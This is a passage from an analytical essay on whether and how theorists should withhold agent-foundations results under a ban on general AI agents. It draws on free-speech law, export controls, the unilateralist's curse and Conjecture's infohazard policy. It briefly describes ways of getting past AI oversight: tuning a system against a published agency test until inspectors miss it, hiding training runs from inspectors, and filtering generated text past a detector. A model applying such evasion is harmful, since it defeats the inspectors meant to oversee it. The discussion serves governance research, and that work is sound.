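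Requiring researchers to get a license before they publish is also a prior restraint. In 1978 the Justice Department advised the White House that the arms export rules were unconstitutional as applied to cryptographic ideas developed by private scientists. Pierce reached the same conclusion, largely because the rules did not require a court to review each refusal. He proposed that Congress authorize a limited review system with proper safeguards. The government can also restrain people who have agreed by contract to submit their writing for review, as former intelligence officers have.

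Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method called Snuffle as a paper and as computer code. The State Department told him he needed an arms export licence. He sued in 1995, and a district judge ruled that computer code is speech and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, a panel of the federal appeals court agreed by two votes to one in 1999. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. The full court then agreed to rehear the case, which meant the panel's ruling no longer counted as precedent. After the government relaxed its rules, the rehearing never took place.

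A theorem probably has stronger protection than code. Code can both explain a method and make a computer carry it out, and in later cases American courts have let governments regulate the second function. A theorem does nothing until someone understands and applies it. After Bernstein sued, the State Department conceded that its ruling covered his code and not his paper. But a court did block Morland's article, which was not executable either, so a court might still stop a theorem if Congress had passed a specific law and the government could show a grave danger.

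### China and the European Union

Chinese officials have more freedom to suppress research. China's law on state secrets, revised in 2024, covers science and technology, and the government also requires export licences for a list of technologies that includes some AI methods. The constitution promises freedom of speech, but Chinese courts do not overturn laws that violate it.

The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects scientific research, though governments may limit it by law where necessary and proportionate. The EU's export rules exempt basic scientific research and information already in the public domain, but officials can interpret these exemptions narrowly. In 2012 the Dutch government required the virologist Ron Fouchier to get an export licence before publishing experiments that had made bird flu spread between ferrets through the air. He got the licence but challenged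 the requirement. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, but an appeals court set that ruling aside in 2015 without settling whether scientific papers need licences. Each member state is mainly responsible for its own national security, so secrecy rules differ across the Union.

Under an international agreement such as the one Scher and colleagues propose, a theorem that is secret in China could therefore be protected speech in the United States. A violator could obtain the theorem if even one country allowed its publication.

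### Control by subject and control by use

Controls work best when a reader can recognize the forbidden material without predicting what it will lead to. Pierce's history of voluntary censorship supports this. During the First World War, American officials asked the press to withhold harmful information under rules from three departments, but publications that had not agreed to the rules printed it. In the Second World War, the Office of Censorship issued a narrow code that named the types of military information to withhold, and compliance was generally good. Greater public support for the second war may explain the difference, but a clear list also makes compliance easier.

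Some material that a ban on general agents might restrict could go on such a list, because an official can recognize a chip design, a method of hiding a training run from inspectors, or a training algorithm that needs a tenth of the usual computation. Secrecy orders and export licences could cover much of this if the author sought a patent or did not intend to publish. Compulsory prepublication review, with prompt access to a court, might cover the rest.

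A list of forbidden results in agent foundations would have to define them by subject or by use. The subject "how agents reason and decide" is easy to recognize, but nearly everything in it is harmless, and it includes the theorems a ban is supposed to give people time to prove. Defining results by use would require reviewers to predict how each one would be used. If one paper in a hundred were dangerous and reviewers judged both dangerous and harmless papers correctly nine times in ten, which is very optimistic, then out of a thousand papers they would stop nine of the ten dangerous ones along with 99 harmless ones.

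Under American law, a forecast of harm is an especially weak ground for secrecy. A judge who followed Justice Stewart's opinion in the Pentagon Papers case would want proof of direct and immediate harm, but a theory's uses may take years to appear. By the time the government had that proof, other people would probably know the theory too.

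## Deciding which theoretical results to withhold

Under a ban, courts and patent offices would stop very few papers in agent foundations, so theorists would make most decisions about publishing, either alone or through a panel they agreed to obey. They would sometimes release a result that helps someone violate the ban, or withhold one that would have helped people make agents safe.

### What makes a result dangerous to publish

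*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) lists the factors that determine whether a publication helps people who would misuse it more than people who would prevent the misuse. A publication does little harm if attackers would have found the knowledge anyway, cannot understand it, or lack the means to apply it. Its value to defenders depends on what they already knew, how many of them would work on a defence, whether a good defence exists, and how hard that defence is to spread.

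Publishing a result does harm only if several conditions all hold, so their probabilities roughly multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that a violator has a 50 percent chance of failing to find the result alone, a 40 percent chance of understanding the published version, and a 10 percent chance of having the chips to use it. Publication then makes a difference in 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1, or 2 percent, of cases.

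The people who gain most from a publication are skilled enough to apply its results but not to discover them, a range of ability that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". In agent foundations, this range includes even excellent engineering teams, which would probably not have invented logical induction. It excludes most weaker teams, because most theory leaves so much work undone that only a strong team could use it. AI systems that write code and rediscover theorems reduce the skill needed both to apply a result and to discover it. A new concept of agency may therefore be more worth withholding than the solution to a well-known problem, which a ban violator's model might find without the publication.

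Researchers often defend publishing a risky paper by saying that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude this argument from the decision, because everyone in a field can make it. They suggest asking which decision one would want the whole field to make.

Openness usually helps defenders in computer security. A company that learns of a flaw in its software can often write a patch within weeks and send it to every user automatically. In nuclear engineering, openness helps attackers more, since plans for a uranium centrifuge don't help anyone defend against a bomb. Theory of agency falls between the two. Inspectors could use a test for agents immediately, but alignment theory gives no protection against a violator who ignores it, and no lawful builder could apply it to a general agent until the ban ended. The benefit of publishing alignment theory would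 therefore come late, but it may be very large, because people need the theory before they can safely lift the ban.

Some knowledge meant for defense also helps violators. Researchers at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, along with a system to detect its articles. After they filtered out the articles the detector caught, the rest were harder to detect unless the detector trained on many of them. A violator could likewise use a published test for agency to adjust a system until inspectors no longer recognized it as an agent. An inspectorate might do better to publish the theory behind its test and keep the test private.

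Ezell and Richardson point out that findings about AI can also add to risk indirectly, by increasing hype or worsening races between developers. Under a ban, a celebrated theorem might persuade a government that general agents were within reach and that a rival was about to build one, even if the theorem were useless to engineers.

### Errors in screening

Suppose a reviewer examines 100 results, 2 of which would help someone violate the ban. The reviewer withholds 80 percent of the hazardous results and 10 percent of the harmless ones. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured such rates for agent foundations. On average, the reviewer withholds about 11 results, fewer than 2 of them hazardous, and releases 0.4 hazardous results.

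A second reviewer with the same error rates would reduce one kind of mistake and increase the other.

| Rule | Hazardous results held | Harmless results held | Hazardous results released |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 1.6 | 9.8 | 0.4 |
| Hold only if both reviewers object | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Hold if either reviewer objects | 1.9 | 18.6 | 0.1 |

The last two rows hold only if the reviewers make their mistakes independently. Two theorists who learned the subject from the same papers would often make the same mistake, so the real gains would be smaller.

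Whether screening is worthwhile depends on what the mistakes cost. Let $b$ be the share of results that are hazardous, $s$ the share of those that reviewers catch, and $f$ the share of harmless results that they hold. If releasing a hazardous result does harm $H$ and holding a harmless one costs $C$, screening pays when

$$b\,s\,H > (1-b)\,f\,C$$

With one reviewer and the figures above, $H$ must be at least 6 times $C$. If only one result in a thousand is hazardous, $H$ must be at least about 125 times $C$. Theory has rarely reached the builders of AI systems, which suggests that $b$ is small. But anyone who thinks a single release could lead to catastrophe will think $H$ easily exceeds even the higher threshold. People then disagree mostly about how likely a violator is to turn a theorem into a working agent.

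Some of the costs can be estimated. *An Alignment Journal*, which describes a planned journal for alignment research, gives an expected reviewer payment of about $3,000 per paper and puts the cost of producing a typical American research paper at $50,000 to $200,000. At those prices, reviewing 100 results would cost $300,000, and the ten or so harmless results on hold would have cost $500,000 to $2 million to produce. Holding harmless results by mistake would probably cost more than the reviewing.

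The longer a ban lasts, the less likely screening is to catch every hazardous result. If theorists produced 1,000 results and the same rates held, 20 would be hazardous, and the chance of catching all 20 would be about 1 percent. Reviewers could still reduce the number of dangerous publications and delay the first.

### The unilateralist's curse

Several groups may find the same result, and a panel that reviews only one group's work cannot stop the others from publishing it. Suppose 20 groups know a hazardous result, and each independently has a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe and publishing it. The probability that at least one group publishes it is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64 percent.

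Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe the general problem. Each of $N$ groups estimates the value $V$ of publishing, with a random error, and publishes if its estimate is positive. When $V$ is negative, the probability that at least one group publishes is

$$P = 1 - F(-V)^N$$

where $F(-V)$ is the chance that one group's error is too small to make publication look good. If the errors follow a bell curve and publishing is harmful by one standard deviation, a single group publishes 16 percent of the time. Four groups publish about half the time, and with 20 groups the figure is 97 percent. The model does not assume that anyone is selfish or biased. It resembles the winner's curse at auctions, which Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, uses to introduce the subject: the winning bidder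 may have paid too much, since nobody else thought the item was worth that price.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that groups whose members disagree begin by sharing their evidence and reasoning. This may settle the disagreement, but when it is about whether to release information, the discussion itself could spread the hazardous information.

A group that can't consult the others could raise its own standard by asking how good publication would be if every other group had decided against it. In one version of the model, where true values vary as much as the errors do, a group that knows of one other should publish only if its estimate of publication's value exceeds 0.54 standard deviations. With four groups, the threshold is 1 standard deviation. To use this rule, theorists would need a rough idea of how many others had found the same result.

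The groups could also agree to defer to an existing institution or a majority vote, even when they privately disagreed. In the example with 20 groups, the chance that a majority would wrongly judge the result safe is less than one in a billion if their errors are independent. A much weaker rule, requiring a group to get one other group's agreement before publishing, would still reduce the probability of release from 64 to 26 percent. Requiring agreement from two others would reduce it to about 8 percent.

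American microbiologists took a similar approach in 1974, when they agreed to stop experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss the risks. They kept to the agreement until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines for resuming the work. The few dozen theorists of agency could also meet in one room and vote on what to withhold, but someone violating the ban who had found a withheld result independently would have no reason to obey the vote.

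Restraint may also weaken over time. The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realized in 1939 that uranium might make a bomb possible, and he vowed to tell nobody. After war broke out, he confided in colleagues because he feared a German bomb, and so helped start the British project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. Under a ban lasting decades, each group would have many occasions to reconsider, so its chance of eventually publishing could be much higher than its chance of publishing at first.

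Requiring every group to agree before publication errs as badly as letting any one group publish, but in the opposite direction. If each of 20 groups can veto a safe and useful result, and each independently has a 5 percent chance of wrongly fearing it, at least one will block it 64 percent of the time.

Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly favour conformity, because mavericks and dissidents brought about much of what people now regard as progress. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers although most colleagues with access to them presumably disapproved. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasizes this concession in its case against the principle of conformity. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past scholars may have been so deferential that a little unilateralism helped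 them. The historical record is good evidence about ordinary disclosures but weak evidence about a rare disclosure with enormous consequences, since few past cases were of that kind.

### Whom alignment ideas help

Some alignment researchers think almost any idea about AI should stay private. They argue that people trying to build powerful AI are more numerous and better funded than people trying to align it, so a published idea helps the builders more. They also think a design for an aligned system is usually only a few changes away from a dangerous one. In *Orthogonal*, Leake announced an agent-foundations group that would follow a cautious version of this view. Its default was to put its work in unlisted posts, which only people with the link can read.

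Other researchers reply that ideas that substantially improve AI are very hard to find, and that AI developers ignore most ideas until experiments show they work. They argue that the valuable information is which ideas are correct, and that a theorist who hasn't tested any ideas doesn't have that information to reveal. They add that people who are too afraid to examine their own insights keep overestimating them.

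A ban would weaken the argument for near-total privacy, which depends partly on how many of a paper's readers are building general AI agents. Most of today's builders would stop while theorists could continue, so a larger share of readers would be working on safety. But the remaining builders would be violating the ban, and by definition would not wait for the safety work. The case for publishing is also somewhat weaker if a violator's AI system can easily test hundreds of untried ideas. That is a good reason to be careful with ideas that a program can test on an ordinary computer, but a weaker reason to withhold definitions or philosophical arguments.

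### Work that must be done in sequence

The usual way to balance progress against danger is differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that improve safety (Nielsen 2024, *Notes on Differential Technological Development*). Researchers sometimes justify work that makes AI more powerful by saying it advances alignment even more. In *A note about differential technological development*, Soares rejects most such claims because he thinks they ignore the order in which the work has to happen.

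In his simplified model, alignment requires 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces that many people work on at once. The other 100 consist of four projects that take 25 years each, however many people join. If general AI is 26 years away and a piece of research brings it two years closer, nobody can finish the four projects in time, even if that research completes the other 900 person-years.

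Soares thinks that developing a theoretical understanding of minds and optimization is mostly slow work, since a field may need a new generation to replace its first bad concepts. He therefore accepts more capability risk from agent foundations than from most alignment research. He also expects that if such theory were powerful enough to improve AI, it would have solved a large part of the alignment problem. He still wants theorists to avoid publishing major advances that are especially likely to bring general AI closer. He warns that unusual research is less likely than mainstream work to bring it closer, but could have a larger effect if it did.

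If a ban lasted 50 years, losing two of them would leave plenty of time for a 25-year project, so this objection would matter much less. The greater concern would be that a violator might succeed before the theory was ready. Secrecy can reduce that risk by keeping results from violators, but it can also increase it by delaying the theory. Suppose, again for illustration, that a 25-year project has five stages, each done by a different group, and that each result stays private for three years before the next group sees it. The four waits add 12 years. If violators have a 1 percent chance of success each year, the total risk rises from 22 percent over 25 years to 31 percent over 37. Secrecy would have to cut the yearly risk by about a third to keep the total at 22 percent.

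This calculation favours sharing results quickly with other theorists, though not necessarily with the public. It depends on Soares being right that adding people cannot shorten the work. A reply to the forum question *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research* cites an interview in which Christiano appears to disagree. If more people could shorten the work, publishing results that attract new theorists would be more valuable.

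One commenter on Soares's note thought the important quantity was the time between understanding the basic path to general AI and reaching superintelligence. They guessed that each doubling of that time might be worth 0.5 to 1 percent of the value of the future. A ban could greatly lengthen this period if theorists described the path while nobody was allowed to follow it. That would be a strong argument for publishing, but only if the ban held.

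### What openness provides

Kosoy shares her theoretical work openly but would not speculate to Petillo about what would make AI more powerful. She released video lectures on her research programme in 2024 and a paper on infra-Bayesian theory in April 2025, and in between she asked who might want to join a mentorship programme.

Her own programme shows how hard it may be to keep these apart. In the same interview she described her search for a "frugal universal prior", a set of starting assumptions broad enough to cover many kinds of environments but structured enough for an algorithm to learn efficiently. AIXI has the breadth but not the efficiency, so a successful version could supply much of what it lacks as a practical design. Kosoy also hopes that her theory might lead to new algorithms for building AI. A general description of the goal is of little use to someone violating the ban,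 but publishing the algorithm would be a very different decision, even though it would be the natural conclusion of work she has done in public.

Kosoy has a practical reason to publish openly, because she considers the shortage of theorists the main obstacle to progress. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, she asked donors to pay for a third researcher in her group, but raised nothing. Hiding work that might attract students and funding would make it harder for such a small field to grow.

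Openness also helps people find mistakes. The planned alignment journal would pay outside experts to check proofs and conceptual arguments, and publish a reviewer's account of each accepted paper's strengths and weaknesses. Mathematicians can now check proofs by computer, which makes undetected logical errors less likely. But a computer cannot check whether a definition of "agent" or "shutdown" captures what people meant by it. Theorists need critics for that, preferably ones who do not share their assumptions.

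The strongest reason for openness comes at the end of a ban, when somebody claims to have solved alignment and asks for permission to build. Ezell and Bucknall's *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* argues from the history of the tobacco, drug and chemical industries that developers often control the evidence about their own systems and may have incentives to conceal or distort it. Cryptographers can show that a proof exists without revealing it, but the public would also need to know what the theorem assumes and whether real machines satisfy those assumptions. MIRI's private research had a milder form of this problem, since outsiders could not tell why it had failed. Even if theorists withhold results during a ban, they would have to disclose a great deal before anyone could reasonably agree to end it.

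### Between full publication and silence

Theorists could publish some parts of a result and withhold others, or choose who sees it and when. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) is a detailed attempt by an AI safety company to organize such choices. It sorts projects into three levels:

- secret, for people named on a written list
- private, for certain groups, which may include other organizations
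- public, for everyone

At Conjecture, any technical or conceptual project that might conceivably improve AI capabilities starts as secret. Conjecture counts "a new specific theory" that leads to faster training as a hazard. It would also hide its interest in using a published technique to speed up training, to avoid drawing attention to the technique. A coordinator knows about every secret and private project, and deliberate leaks lead to dismissal. Staff who are asked directly should admit that they are keeping secrets and explain why.

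Conjecture limits access even inside the company because the risk of a leak grows with the number of people who know a secret. If each of 30 people has a 99 percent chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do is 74 percent. With 95 percent reliability it falls to 21 percent, and with 90 percent to 4 percent. But Conjecture acknowledges that most ideas are valuable mainly because they help other people think, and need-to-know rules sacrifice much of that value.

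Making private work public requires the agreement of every project member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders, so any one member can block a release. If a project had ten members and each independently had a 5 percent chance of wrongly objecting to a safe result, they would block it about 40 percent of the time. The policy would work better for theory if a large majority could overrule one objector. It also gives much more guidance on who may know a result than on how to judge whether the result is dangerous, which is the harder problem in agent foundations.

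Different groups would also need some agreement about secrecy. *Don't share information exfohazardous on others' AI risk* proposes that people keep quiet about an idea if the person who told them considers it dangerous, even if they disagree. ("Exfohazardous" information is dangerous to spread, though it may be harmless to know.) Otherwise, groups with different views would leak each other's secrets or stop talking to each other. The rule covers only what someone learned from the worried person, so one very anxious theorist can't silence a whole field.

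Delaying publication is useful when someone can use the time to prepare. OpenAI held back the larger versions of its language model GPT-2 for several months in 2019, and two master's students at Brown University built and released their own version to show that the delay was futile. Software companies delay disclosing a vulnerability so that they can prepare a patch. Under a ban, the nearest equivalent would be delaying a paper that shows how to train a system with a tenth of the usual computation. Authorities could use the time to lower the limit on unmonitored chips and find clusters above the new limit. They could not prepare in this way for a general theory of agency, so a fixed delay would mostly slow other theorists.

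A theorist might also publish a theorem without its algorithm. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that basic insights, detailed results, code and finished tools each help different people, and that less skilled attackers gain most from the practical parts. Kosoy and Pathak, for example, could have announced that a fast learning algorithm existed for their class of problems and kept the details private. But in many such papers the algorithm is the proof, so other theorists would have to trust the claim or rely on a private check. A violator would also learn from the announcement that the algorithm was worth searching for, and might need little more help if a capable AI system could do the searching.

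For a result of this kind, a closed international institute might be better. Its members could check each other's algorithms and build on them without waiting for publication, and they would decide what to release by a single vote, which would remove the unilateralist's curse among them. But by Conjecture's arithmetic, an institute with 60 members, each 99 percent reliable, would have a 55 percent chance of keeping every secret. Governments might also send people whose main task was to bring the results home. These risks are good reasons to reserve the institute for efficient methods of learning and planning, and to leave concepts, definitions and most impossibility theorems in the open, where they can attract critics and students.

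### Whether closed groups do worse

An institute like this would do little good if secrecy made its research much worse. Joseph and Poznansky (2024) report in *Secret Innovation* that scholars broadly agree that organizations innovate more when their employees share ideas freely. Yet American intelligence and defence agencies often discourage internal sharing, and small secretive teams there conceived radical innovations such as satellites and the internet.

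Joseph and Poznansky explain this with a mathematical model of a researcher and a manager in a public agency. In an open agency, the manager has to approve even a pilot study, and refuses controversial ideas for fear of being blamed if they go wrong. In a secretive agency, the researcher can run the pilot without telling the manager, at greater personal risk, and ask for approval once there is evidence that the idea works. The manager prefers not to look, even if looking takes no effort, because ignorance reduces the manager's share of the blame. This can happen even when the two want exactly the same thing.

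In Joseph and Poznansky's model, secretive agencies pursue riskier ideas but don't necessarily do better research. Their cases include CORONA, the first American reconnaissance satellite, and MKULTRA, in which the CIA tried to master mind control. Secret research may also look more productive than it is, because outsiders hear about famous successes but little about ordinary failures.

The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz argued in 1989 that secrecy works well only for a short time. In his view, people from open science bring good habits with them, as they did to the Manhattan Project, but without outside critics they eventually settle technical disputes by political strength and avoid admitting things that would embarrass powerful people. If he was right, secrecy would be a poor fit for a ban that might last for decades. However, he offered few examples, and some secretive organizations have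 done good work for a long time. The NSA, for instance, knew of an important method for attacking codes years before academics published it.

Codebreakers and satellite engineers can check their work without outsiders, because they can see whether the decoded message is readable or the satellite returns photographs. Theorists of general agents would have no such test under a ban. They would depend on criticism more than other secret researchers do, so a closed group of them would probably lose more by excluding critics.

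Joseph and Poznansky's model also suggests a danger specific to a ban. The director of a lawful institute would be reluctant to approve a project that looked like designing a general agent, even if its purpose was alignment. A researcher who believed in the project could use the institute's secrecy to start it without permission, and the director would have a reason not to ask. The institute would therefore need inspectors who could look at everything and would share the blame if they missed something.
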